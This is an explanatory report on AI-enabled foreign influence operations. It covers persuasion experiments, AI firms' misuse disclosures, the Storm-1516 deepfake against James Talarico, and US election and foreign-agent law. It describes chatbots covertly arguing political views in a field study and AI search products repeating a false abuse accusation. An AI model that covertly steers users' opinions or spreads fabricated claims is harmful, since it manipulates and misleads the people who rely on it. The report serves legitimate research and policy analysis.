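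The same experiments cast doubt on the value of personalisation, GoLaxy's main selling point. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. Models were more persuasive when researchers told them to supply plenty of facts and evidence, although this also made their claims less accurate. The researchers personalised with short statements of opinion and demographic details, while GoLaxy claimed to use years of social media activity, which might work better. Profiles may also help a campaign choose whom to approach, which the experiments did not test.

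*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports experiments that tested chatbots on voters before real elections. Among some 2,300 Americans in 2024, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters toward her by about four points on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points.

AI can also get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models ask them to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. They changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but changed behaviour mainly among those who did. A foreign state might therefore gain more by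 getting sympathisers to act, as Ionov did with the Uhuru movement, than by trying to convert opponents.

However, an AI persona that poses as a human cannot keep sending long, statistic-filled replies instantly without giving itself away, and this limits how persuasive it can be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems beat elite debaters, including former world champions, by 4.6 points. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. A persona limited in this way would still argue about as well as a coached elite debater, and its operator could run thousands of them at once.

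All these studies paid their participants. Because the researchers assigned people to conversations at random, they can show that the conversations changed people's survey answers, and they can compare models and tactics fairly. They cannot show whether someone would answer a stranger's message, keep talking about Taiwan when tired, or come across the opposing argument the next day. They also cannot show whether people whose survey answers changed would vote differently.

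The response rate alone could greatly change the result. Suppose a persona contacts 10,000 people, and 200 of them have a real conversation that moves their opinions by ten points. The average shift across all 10,000 is then 0.2 points. If that shift faded as it did in the 2025 follow-up, less than half of it would remain after a month.

A field experiment published in November 2026 supports this caution. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose chatbot. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Eight weeks of these covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a tenth of the 0.36 from one openly persuasive conversation. In terms of a yes-or-no vote on a basic income, the covert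 arguments produced a shift of about 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the open conversation produced a shift of 21 points.

The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject. Those who had more of these conversations were no more persuaded. People in this group were also somewhat more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

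The experiment is closer to a company secretly adjusting its own chatbot than to a foreign persona approaching strangers. A persona can bring up politics whenever it likes, but unlike an assistant that people already use, it must first get them to talk to it. On present evidence, this is a covert operator's main difficulty. Velez and colleagues also told participants that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, and the effects of deception lasting years have not been measured.

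### What AI companies see and publish

AI companies can sometimes see the requests behind an influence operation. In June 2026, alongside the data-centre campaign, OpenAI described a second group of Chinese users, who called their accounts a "water army". They ordered short comments in bulk and specified that cartoons should show President Trump but never China's leader, Xi Jinping. They also asked for help designing a system to collect "harmful" posts by "key persons". A platform would have seen only the finished comments and cartoons, not these requests.

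OpenAI traced some of this output to X, where most of the posts it found from the two campaigns drew little or no engagement. It put the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads, because the posts stayed on one platform and did not reach a wider audience. The company published examples, screenshots and its reasons for suspecting China, but did not name the contractor behind the data-centre campaign or the provinces that were probably paying for it.

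An AI provider also sees only part of a campaign. A related set of X accounts falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data, but none of them appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI linked them to the campaign by their behaviour on X, which any outside researcher could have studied.

OpenAI also had an interest in the subject, since one campaign opposed the data centres it needs and the other attacked the company. It said it had no evidence that either campaign spread far. Even so, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected the findings to fuel claims by Republicans and supporters of AI that foreigners were meddling in the data-centre debate. When disclosure is voluntary, a company can publish the cases that suit it and withhold the rest, and outsiders cannot check whether it has done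 so.

Other companies have reported similar findings. According to Drozdiak, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had disabled accounts that used its model Claude to produce material for Russian state media. The material included fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the country's 2025 elections. The disclosure came about a year after the vote.

An April 2025 Anthropic report described a business much like the one GoLaxy advertised. An unnamed operator sold influence to clients in several countries and used Claude to decide when more than 100 personas should comment, like or share. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral.

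Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) found that operators linked to Iran accounted for about three quarters of influence operations' use of its Gemini models. They used Gemini mostly for research, translation and drafting. Their share of use gives little indication of how many people read the results.

### Whether the law should make them report

No general federal law requires an American AI company to report a foreign influence operation it finds among its users. FARA doesn't, because renting out a model does not make the company a foreign agent. California requires the largest developers to report "critical safety incidents", but its definition covers events such as deaths, injuries and loss of control over a model, so ordinary propaganda would not qualify.

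Federal law also does not require AI companies to check every customer's identity, as banks must. Sanctions give them a strong reason to know who their customers are, but a company can screen names against a list without learning who is behind an account. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, and the Chinese operators used VPNs to get around this. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies, mainly to counter cyberattacks.

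The argument for a reporting duty is that the provider may be the only party outside the operation with evidence of who ordered it. The contractor's work reports were far better evidence of who directed the operation than anything visible on X. If providers reported quickly, platforms could look for the matching accounts and investigators could look for helpers in the United States. The duty would also make it harder for a company to withhold an embarrassing case.

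Privacy is a serious objection, because people tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their politics. A badly drafted reporting duty would encourage companies to report anyone who writes in Chinese about American policy, and the mistakes would mostly harm immigrants and dissidents. Identity checks would be worse for them, because a Chinese dissident has good reason not to give passport details to a company that the Chinese state might hack.

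The law on child sexual abuse material is a partial model for a duty to report influence operations. It requires online providers to report such material when they know about it, but not to search for it. That limit matters because a search that the government orders a company to make may count as a government search under the Fourth Amendment. Congress could similarly require companies to report only operations they have already investigated and confidently attributed to a foreign state or its contractor. But unlike abuse material, a complaint about electricity prices is not illegal in itself, so the reports would depend much more on judgement. Companies might also investigate less if every finding created paperwork.

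The other objection is that operators can avoid American companies altogether by running "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, on their own machines. GoLaxy's public platform already uses one, DeepSeek. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues make the problem look worse. Adding a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about six points to nine, at least matching a version of GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time.

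Restricting chip exports would help only a little. Benson and Goldstein found that a shortage of advanced chips appeared to slow another Chinese company, Geedge Networks, which was trying to predict dissent from huge amounts of intercepted data. Persuasion needs far less computing power, and some open models run on a laptop.

A reporting duty would still catch some operators, since the Chinese users in OpenAI's report chose ChatGPT even though they had Chinese alternatives, for reasons OpenAI could not determine. If reporting became compulsory, the more careful contractors would probably switch to models they run on their own machines. They would still need accounts on American platforms to reach Americans, which GoLaxy found harder to obtain than the text.

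## The Talarico deepfake: synthetic media in an election

On 20 October 2026 an account on X posted a video of a young man who said that James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, had sexually assaulted him years earlier, when Talarico was his teacher. The accusation was false, and AI probably generated the young man. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, the Russian operation behind the French articles with leaked AI prompts. Storm-1516 needed only one account that could pass as real for a day, whereas GoLaxy wanted hundreds of durable personas. Several American laws nearly prohibit what the operation did, but each has a gap that leaves this video out.

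### How the video spread

The account used the name of Zyon Lewis, a real former pupil of Talarico's in San Antonio. The next day Lewis told a fact-checker that he was not the man in the video and that Talarico had never abused him, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026). He suspected that someone had taken pictures from his Facebook page, and he called the result "very bad AI". A detection tool rated both clips in the post more than 99 per cent likely to be AI-generated. Such tools make mistakes, but Lewis's denial is separate evidence that the video was fake.

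The video drew more than 850,000 views in its first day, until X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026), a partisan newsletter, describes how the video spread. Someone opened the account in September and waited a month. Fifteen bots shared the video at once, and then a right-wing account with 185,000 followers picked it up. If that is right, the video got its reach the way Rybar's tweets did, from an account that already had an audience.

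Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, attributed the video to Storm-1516 within a day. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) reports that Darren Linvill, a media forensics expert at Clemson University, found that accounts sharing the new material had also shared the operation's earlier work. In 2024 Storm-1516 made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president. This is good evidence for a platform deciding whether to close an account, but it doesn't identify anyone a prosecutor could charge.

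Almost 24 hours after the post, NewsGuard asked several AI products about the allegation. Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results, all repeated the falsehood. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's analysis and once ran the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, blames a "data void". A chatbot that searches for information about a new claim may find only the claim, because nobody has had time to publish a rebuttal. Brandt adds that Storm-1516 may have benefited from the chatbots by accident. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) had already reported the weakness in July.

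X took down the original posts, but copies were still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares. A second video, probably from the same operation, attacked Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio. It imitated a newscast and attributed invented claims to a former intern of Brown's. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, called it a "fairly low-tech fake".

Another Russian operation was using celebrities. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) describes clips on X in which deepfakes of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher urged people not to vote for Democrats. Graphika's *Russia-Aligned Influence Operation Targets US Midterm Candidates, German State Elections* found that some of the celebrity clips instead used real footage of Roberts and Sarah Jessica Parker, with text added to make the two actresses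 seem to promote a slogan calling all Democrats criminals.

Meduza reports that Bloomberg found inflated view counts on such posts. A clip might reach 200,000 views in an hour and then stop, with almost no likes or reposts. Nobody has shown that the Talarico figures were inflated in the same way, but 850,000 views could come from fewer than 850,000 people, and a view count cannot show whether anyone changed their vote.

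### The ban on foreign election spending

Federal law (52 U.S.C. § 30121) bans foreign nationals from spending money on American elections. The ban covers foreign governments, companies and individuals, except permanent U.S. residents. Unlike FARA and Section 951, it applies even when no one acts on American soil, so it reaches Storm-1516's staff wherever they work. But it bans only particular kinds of spending, and a free post on X may not be one of them.

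The statute prohibits "expenditures", which federal law defines as payments made to influence a federal election. Somebody presumably paid the people who made the Talarico video. But criminal penalties apply only when the illegal spending reaches $2,000 in a calendar year, and a single short video can cost much less. Investigators could probably prove that much spending if they had the operation's payroll, but not from the video alone.

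Even with the payroll, prosecutors would have trouble with *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), the leading case on the ban. Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian lawyer working in New York, wanted to print flyers supporting Barack Obama and hand them out in Central Park. A three-judge federal court held that Congress could stop him. Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote that the country may exclude foreigners from activities that are part of governing, much as it keeps them from voting and serving on juries. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision without an opinion.

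Kavanaugh upheld the ban partly by reading it narrowly, so that foreigners remain free to engage in issue advocacy, meaning speech that does not expressly call for a candidate's election or defeat. A Russian agency therefore breaks the law if it pays for the message "Vote against Talarico", but probably not if it pays for a false accusation of a sexual crime that doesn't tell people how to vote.

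The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, has a slightly broader test. Its regulations treat a message as express advocacy if a reasonable person could interpret it only as encouragement to elect or defeat a candidate. A lawyer could argue that an attack on a candidate's character two weeks before an election has no other purpose. But the post never mentioned the election, and a viewer could equally take it as a victim's plea to be believed. The test depends on how the audience would understand the message, so the operators' motive would not decide the outcome.

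The celebrity clips come closer to being independent expenditures because they did tell people how to vote. But the definition of an independent expenditure refers to a "clearly identified candidate", and a general appeal not to vote for Democrats names a party rather than a candidate.

Federal law also bars foreigners from paying for "electioneering communications", even those that don't say how to vote. These are messages that name a federal candidate, reach that candidate's voters and appear within 60 days of a general election. The Talarico video would have qualified if it had aired on Texas television. However, the definition covers only broadcast, cable and satellite, because Congress wrote it in 2002. The Honest Ads Act, a bill introduced repeatedly since 2017, would extend it to paid online advertisements but not to unpaid posts.

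Congress could probably go further. The *Bluman* court expressly left open whether Congress could restrict other kinds of foreign speech, and people posting from Russia have a much weaker constitutional claim than the *Bluman* plaintiffs, who lived lawfully in the United States. The harder problem is drafting a law that covers a foreign state's false accusations but not a foreign newspaper's report of a true one.

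### Impersonating a candidate

Commentators often confuse the spending ban with 52 U.S.C. § 30124, which covers fraudulent misrepresentation. That section bars candidates, their employees and their agents from falsely claiming to speak for a rival candidate or party in a way that damages that rival. It also bars anyone from posing as a candidate or party to raise money.

In 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the FEC to write a regulation applying this provision to deepfakes. In September 2024 the Commission declined and instead issued an interpretive rule stating that the provision applies whatever technology a person uses. A campaign that faked a rival's voice could therefore break the law, just as one that forged the rival's letterhead could. The rule created no new duties and did not extend the provision to anyone new.

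The Regulatory Review appears to confuse the two provisions when it treats one provision's restriction to candidates and their agents as a general limit on the FEC's authority.

The Talarico video falls outside the misrepresentation provision for two reasons. Storm-1516 is not, as far as anyone knows, a candidate's agent, and the man in the video claimed to be a victim speaking for himself. The provision concerns pretending to speak for a campaign, so it would not clearly have covered the video even if Talarico's opponent had made it.

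### The Texas deepfake offence

In 2019 Texas became the first state to make election deepfakes a crime. Section 255.004(d) of its Election Code applies to anyone who creates a "deep fake video" and causes it to be published or distributed within 30 days of an election, intending to injure a candidate or influence the result. The maximum penalty is a year in county jail and a $4,000 fine, according to Route Fifty's *States Try to Stop Political Deepfake Videos* (2019).

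At first sight, the offence fits well. The video appeared 14 days before the election, and its makers are very unlikely to have had an innocent purpose. The definition covers a video that is meant to deceive and seems to show "a real person" doing something that never happened. That person need not be the candidate, so a fake of Lewis qualifies. If the operators had invented a pupil instead of impersonating one, the definition would not have covered the video, although the harm to Talarico would have been the same.

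The offence fails instead because, under Section 251.006 of the Texas Election Code, the part of the code that contains it "does not apply to a candidate for an office of the federal government". According to Digital Watch's *Deepfakes in campaign ads expose limits of Texas election law*, this excludes all federal contests, including this Senate race. A prosecutor could argue that the text exempts candidates, and that a Russian video-maker is not a candidate. That argument would still have to overcome federal campaign law, which overrides much state regulation of federal elections. The broader exclusion is the safer reading, and under it the country's first election deepfake law protected neither candidate in the state's biggest race of the year.

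Texas legislators have tried to widen the offence. Two bills would have removed the 30-day window, and one of them would also have added a second, less serious offence. Another bill would have extended the offence from video to images, audio and text. *H.B. No. 366* would have required officeholders, candidates, political committees and people who spend more than $100 on political advertising to disclose altered media. Digital Watch reports that both chambers passed versions of the reforms, but none became law, so the 30-day limit remains.

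The offence may also be unconstitutional. In *Ex parte Stafford* (2023), a Texas appeals court struck down subsection (b) of the same section, and the state's highest criminal court later affirmed the decision. Subsection (b) made it a crime to misrepresent the source of a campaign communication in order to injure a candidate or influence an election. That wording comes close to describing covert influence, but the court found that it also threatened anonymous speech and satire, which the First Amendment protects.

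The deepfake offence in subsection (d) survived because the case did not concern it. An article in the National Law Review argues that it has a better chance in court because it targets a clearly defined kind of malicious fabrication. Requiring intent to deceive also helps, since satirists usually want the audience to get the joke. But the offence still depends on what a video depicts, and courts scrutinize such laws strictly.

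Texas Penal Code section 33.07, which is not an election law, may be a better fit. It makes it a felony to use another person's name or persona to post messages on a social network, without consent and with intent to harm anyone. Someone did this to Lewis. The law has no 30-day window and no exclusion for federal races, and Texas appeals courts have upheld it against free-speech challenges. Prosecutors would still face the same practical problem as in the Meliorator case, because the person who ran the account is probably in Russia.

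### Bot labels and other states' deepfake laws

Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to communicate with a person in the state while hiding that it is a bot, if the aim is to deceive that person in order to sell something or influence a vote. The law defines a bot as an account whose posts are all, or nearly all, "not the result of a person".

This definition excludes much of what the public calls a bot. If a Russian employee ran the fake Lewis account by hand, the account was not a bot, even though AI made the face and the voice. The fifteen accounts that reportedly shared the video might qualify as bots if software ran them and Californians saw their posts. An AI persona that chats with voters without human help is the clearest case of a bot, but an operator could try to avoid the law by approving each message. The law imposes no duty on platforms, so X did not have to look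 for such accounts.

Even this limited protection has opponents. According to The Regulatory Review, the Justice Department created a task force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws, and the article counts bot-disclosure laws among the task force's targets.

Roughly half the states have passed laws on campaign deepfakes, and many of these only require an advertisement to disclose its use of AI, according to the television station KEYT. Public Citizen's *Tracker* records support from both parties in every state that has passed such a law. *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) describes the kind of material these laws cover: AI-generated advertisements attacking Talarico, which a conservative nonprofit released in June, before the Russian operation. A disclosure rule can change how a domestic group like that one behaves, because regulators can identify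 and find it. A Russian operation posing as a victim will not disclose its use of AI, because doing so would expose the deception.

Judges have been less enthusiastic than legislators. *Kohls v. Bonta* began with Christopher Kohls, who used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice in a parody of one of her campaign advertisements. California then passed two laws in 2024, and Kohls challenged them, joined later by X and others:

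- The first law, AB 2839, prohibited people from distributing materially deceptive election content. It allowed parody with a label, but Kohls argued that a label of the required size would fill the screen. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law within weeks, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025 under the First Amendment.
- The second, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label such content, in some cases within 72 hours of a report. Mendez held that Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for other people's material, overrode it.

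Neither law would have dealt very well with the Talarico video, even if both had survived. They mainly protected candidates and election officials from videos that showed them saying things they never said, whereas a video of a fake accuser harms a candidate without depicting them.

Minnesota's law is broader in this respect, because it covers a deepfake of anyone, made without their consent and intended to injure a candidate or influence an election. Kohls and a Republican state legislator failed to get an injunction against it. The court found that Kohls's labelled parodies were probably not covered and that the legislator had waited too long to sue, so it did not have to decide whether the law was constitutional.

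X challenged the law more directly in April 2025, arguing that it violates the First Amendment, is too vague and conflicts with Section 230. X said that a platform facing criminal penalties would remove any political video that might conceivably count as a deepfake. That is a fair worry about a law that applies to whoever "disseminates" a video, but a much weaker objection to punishing the person who made it. A statute limited to makers who intend to deceive would be easier to defend, though foreign operators could also ignore it more easily.

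### Who is liable when a chatbot repeats the claim

Talarico's obvious legal claim is defamation, against whoever made the video. A suit against the Russian state would fail at once because American law keeps foreign governments immune from libel and slander claims. To sue an individual operator, Talarico would first have to identify that person.

X is almost certainly not liable for hosting the video. Under Section 230, a court cannot treat an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider", and the fake Lewis account provided this video. Section 230 also protects users, so it probably covers the people who reposted the video.

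Google and Microsoft have less certain protection because their products generated new sentences. Section 230 does not protect anyone who is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. The companies can argue that a chatbot answering from web pages is a more fluent search engine, and that the false claim came from Storm-1516. Their opponents can argue that no third party wrote the answer. In a 2023 Supreme Court hearing about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might not be protected, but the Court decided the case without ruling on Section 230.

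The details of each answer could matter a good deal. If a chatbot quotes a post and links to it, another party plainly provided the words. But Google's AI Overview repeated the claim about Talarico and cited sources that, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, did not mention the matter. It is hard to argue that those sources provided the information.

Losing Section 230 protection would not by itself make the companies liable. Talarico is a public figure and would have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. Software has no doubts in this sense, so a court would have to consider what the company's employees knew. They may have known nothing about the claim on the first morning. NewsGuard asked both companies for comment and got no reply. The case would be stronger if a product kept repeating the claim long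 after such a warning reached the employees responsible for it.

Defamation law generally treats a person who repeats an accusation like the person who made it, even when the repetition sounds like a neutral report, as the chatbot's "Talarico has been accused of abuse" does. Somebody had in a sense accused him, but the supposed accuser had made no accusation.

The few existing cases leave most of this open. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge ruled against a radio host who ChatGPT had falsely said was accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer had not believed it, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and the host could not show fault or damage. The judge did not need to consider Section 230. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging that an AI Overview falsely reported a state lawsuit against it. As a business, it may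 not have to prove actual malice, and it says it lost customers, so its claim is a better test of ordinary liability than a politician's would be.

Foreign-influence law provides no recourse against the chatbot companies, because they did not agree to act for Russia and the spending ban applies to Americans only if they knowingly help a foreigner break it. Brandt argues that chatbots should warn users when there is little information about a claim, as many search engines do, but no federal law requires such a warning. Google and Microsoft had announced safeguards in September for the midterms, and Microsoft had acknowledged that election information "changes quickly".

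### Hours to spread, weeks to respond

Most of the known views came in the first day. Only the platform and the fact-checkers acted at a comparable speed, and neither was legally required to.

| Response | How long it takes |
|---|---|
| X suspends the original account | About a day |
| Lewis denies the claim and fact-checkers publish | One day |
| X removes the copies | Incomplete after a week |
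| Platforms act under California's AB 2655, before a court struck it down | Up to 72 hours after a report |
| The FEC votes to pursue a complaint | More than 15 days after it notifies the accused |
| A court orders removal after a defamation ruling | Usually months or more |
| Prosecutors bring a criminal case | Ten months after launch for Tenet Media |

Even if the spending ban clearly applied, the FEC could not have enforced it before the election. The Commission must give the accused 15 days to respond before it can vote to do anything except dismiss a complaint. If Talarico had complained on the day of the post, and the FEC had identified and notified the Russians responsible that afternoon, the response period would have ended on 4 November, the day after the election.

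A court order would not have been much quicker. The Texas Supreme Court held in *Kinney v. Barnes* (2014) that a judge may order someone to remove a statement after finding it defamatory, but may not forbid future speech. One of the failed Texas reforms would have let candidates sue to block misleading advertisements. Even a sympathetic judge would have needed a defendant, some evidence and at least a short hearing, and Texans were already casting early votes that they could not take back.

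Congress set a faster deadline in the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act did not apply to the Talarico video because it was not an intimate image. A similar deadline for election deepfakes would have been too slow to prevent the first 850,000 views, though it might have helped with the copies. It would also require platforms to judge political claims, which is much harder than recognising a nude picture and much more open to abuse by rival campaigns.

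X made a mistake of this kind ten days after the video appeared. It suspended the campaign account of Dan Sullivan, a sitting Republican senator from Alaska, under its rules against inauthentic accounts (Marsden, 2026, *Dan Sullivan’s X account suspended after being flagged as potentially fake*). A second candidate named Dan Sullivan was on the same ballot, and Republicans were already complaining that he would confuse voters. The suspension came in the last week of a close race, and X restored the senator's account the next afternoon without publicly explaining what had happened.

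## Who enforces the American laws, and with what powers

In October 2024 a video appeared to show someone in Pennsylvania tearing up ballots marked for Donald Trump. The next day, the FBI, the intelligence director's office and the federal election-security agency jointly attributed it to Russia. When the Talarico video appeared two years later, a private company, Graphika, quickly attributed it. In between, the Trump administration closed or shrank most of the government offices that attributed such videos and told prosecutors to limit criminal charges against foreign agents. FARA enforcement was already weak because Congress never gave the Justice Department the power to fine unregistered agents or to demand their documents before suing.

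### Who detects, warns and prosecutes

No single agency is in charge of countering foreign influence operations. The main offices, apart from the Treasury with its sanctions, are these:

| Office | Its job | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Malign Influence Center, under the Director of National Intelligence | Combine intelligence and attribute operations | The director's office scaled it back and moved many of its duties elsewhere |
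| FBI Foreign Influence Task Force | Investigate operations and inform states and platforms | The Attorney General disbanded it in February 2025 |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Warn and help state and local election officials | It lost staff and money and stopped much of its election work |
| State Department's counter-disinformation office | Expose foreign propaganda abroad | Congress let its authority lapse in December 2024, and the department closed its successor in April 2025 |
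| Justice Department's National Security Division | Administer FARA and prosecute foreign agents | The Attorney General limited its criminal charges |
| Federal Election Commission (FEC) | Enforce the civil side of the ban on foreign election spending | It lost its quorum in spring 2025 |

The Brennan Center says that moving the influence center's duties to other offices has fragmented the work. The intelligence director's office later named two officials to coordinate work on election threats for 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Hackers are already laying groundwork to disrupt the 2026 midterms* (2026).

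The FEC needs four of its six commissioners to open an investigation or penalise anyone. It dropped to fewer than four at the end of April 2025 and still had too few at the start of 2026. The president nominates commissioners and the Senate confirms them, so these vacancies were a political choice. In Talarico's case, though, the 15-day response period would have outlasted the campaign even with a full Commission.

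### The February 2025 memorandum

Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI task force in a memorandum on 5 February 2025, her first day as Attorney General. She also limited criminal charges under FARA and Section 951 to "conduct similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors", as quoted in Mondaq's *Is the Bondi Memorandum Dead?*, and told the officials who handle FARA to focus on civil enforcement, regulations and public guidance.

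Bondi gave two reasons: to free resources for more pressing priorities, and to end "further weaponization and abuses of prosecutorial discretion". The background to the second reason is that the FBI set up the task force after Russia interfered in the 2016 election, and prosecutors then used FARA against several people close to Trump, including his former campaign chairman Paul Manafort, whom Trump later pardoned.

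The espionage test fits an AI-run campaign poorly, because a persona network publishes opinions instead of collecting secrets as a traditional spy does. The FSB officers behind Meliorator were foreign government actors, but nobody accused them of using it to steal anything. An American company in Tenet Media's position would be even further from espionage.

Closing the task force may have a longer effect than the charging policy. A new Attorney General could withdraw the policy quickly, but rebuilding a team that knows how to trace networks of fake personas would take much longer. According to Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025*, the FBI's counterintelligence staff had concentrated on the theft of secrets before the task force existed, and the task force then supplied many of the Justice Department's influence cases.

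Despite the promise of public guidance, the Department published none of its advisory opinions on FARA in 2025 until September, when a law firm found 17 of them on the Department's website. They then disappeared. In one, the Department had told the American subsidiary of a foreign state broadcaster to register even though its programmes were supposed to be nonpolitical. Such opinions help firms decide whether their own work for a foreign state falls under FARA.

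### The censorship objection

More broadly, the administration complained that these offices had become a means of censoring Americans. Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave that reason for closing the State Department's office. The White House made a similar accusation against CISA, as did the intelligence director's office against its own influence center.

A government that can describe an unwelcome opinion as foreign propaganda can easily pressure a platform to remove it. During the Covid pandemic and the 2020 election, federal officials repeatedly contacted platforms about posts by Americans, and some pressed hard for removals. Two states and several social media users sued. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs had not shown a sufficient link between the government's conduct and their own injuries, so it did not decide whether the officials had violated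 the First Amendment.

But the objection is strongest where an official asks a platform to take down an American's post, and weak where the FBI traces a domain to an RT employee or tells a county clerk that a video of torn ballots is fake. The administration could have responded more narrowly by barring officials from requesting removals and keeping the investigators. Instead, it closed the offices, which also ended work that had nothing to do with moderating speech.

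### Warnings before the midterms

Federal help to the states had been shrinking for more than a year before the November 2026 election. OPB's *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections* (2026) reports that in 2025 the administration ended federal funding for the centre through which local election offices shared information about threats, which was set up after Russia's interference in 2016. Three state election officials said that CISA had stopped providing election-focused security support, according to NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*. CISA did hold a call with state officials in August, which PBS's *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away* describes as one of the agency's first broad outreach efforts for the midterms.

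*Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October, states and technology companies said they were getting less help while AI made deceptive messages cheaper to produce. CNN interviewed nearly a dozen election security experts and concluded that federal channels for warning election officials were at their weakest since 2016, according to Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). The intelligence agencies were still tracking Russian, Chinese and Iranian efforts, but they had become less able to pass on what they knew.

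In 2024, CISA ran a war room on election day and updated reporters every few hours. The New York Times reported that the agency would be "largely absent" in 2026, in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

The loss of experienced people may be the hardest part to reverse. The journalist Jen Fifield told PBS's *Election officials sound alarm over political interference in midterms* that she had counted about 75 election specialists who had resigned, been forced out or lost their units at Homeland Security, Justice and the intelligence agencies. Some of them had brought voting-rights lawsuits, so fewer worked on foreign influence.

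All this is good evidence that the warning system got worse, but nobody has measured whether any particular operation succeeded as a result. A federal warning about the Talarico video might have reached newspapers and chatbots a few hours sooner, or it might have changed very little.

A weak warning system also makes it harder to dispute a false claim of foreign interference. Before the election, senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees were preparing in case Trump alleged such interference to discredit results he disliked. They wanted to be able to reach intelligence officials immediately if he did, according to News From The States' *Dems in Congress say they’re wary Trump won't accept results of election* (2026).

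### Which cases went ahead

The US government put less emphasis on enforcing FARA in 2025 but did not stop. The law firm Saul Ewing, in its annual FARA review, calls this de-emphasis the theme of the year. Lawyers at Mayer Brown say that enforcement "pivoted" and note that most of the cases already under way continued.

The memorandum had its clearest effect in the case of Henry Cuellar, a Democratic congressman accused of taking bribes to help Azerbaijan and a Mexican bank. Prosecutors cited the memorandum when they dropped the foreign-agent charges, and Trump later pardoned Cuellar before trial on the remaining charges. In October 2026 the Department also halted its prosecution of a former CIA analyst accused of secretly helping South Korea, according to Law360's *DOJ To Drop Foreign Agent Case Against Ex-CIA Analyst*. That case was more directly relevant to influence operations because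 the charges concerned articles and media appearances that a South Korean intelligence officer had allegedly directed.

Other cases went ahead even though they hardly resembled espionage. In May 2026 a Miami jury convicted David Rivera, a former Republican congressman, of secretly lobbying for Venezuela under a $50 million contract, according to FARA.us. The Department also kept defending the Uhuru convictions on appeal.

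Most of the later Section 951 cases were closer to the espionage model. *Foreign Agent Crackdown Continues* (Pickard, 2026) reports that a New York jury convicted Lu Jianwang, who ran an unofficial Chinese police station in Manhattan. In November 2026 a grand jury indicted a Russian accused of surveilling a Silicon Valley technology and defence company, according to the Justice Department's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026).

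One case was much closer to an influence operation. Eileen Wang, the mayor of Arcadia, California, agreed in 2026 to plead guilty to acting as an illegal agent of China, according to the Justice Department's *Arcadia, California, Mayor Federally Charged with Acting as Illegal Agent*. An article on Mondaq explains that the case involved U.S. News Center, which posed as a local news site for Chinese Americans and carried Chinese government content without naming the source. AI could now write and translate everything on such a site, but the charge would be the same as long as someone in the United States had agreed to run it under Chinese direction.

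Mayer Brown's lawyers infer from the 2025 cases that enforcement now depends on whether the work was secret and was done for a foreign government, particularly an adversary. If they are right, a paid American helper in a Chinese or Russian AI-run campaign still faces a real risk of prosecution. A helper working for a friendly government probably faces less risk, although FARA makes no such distinction.

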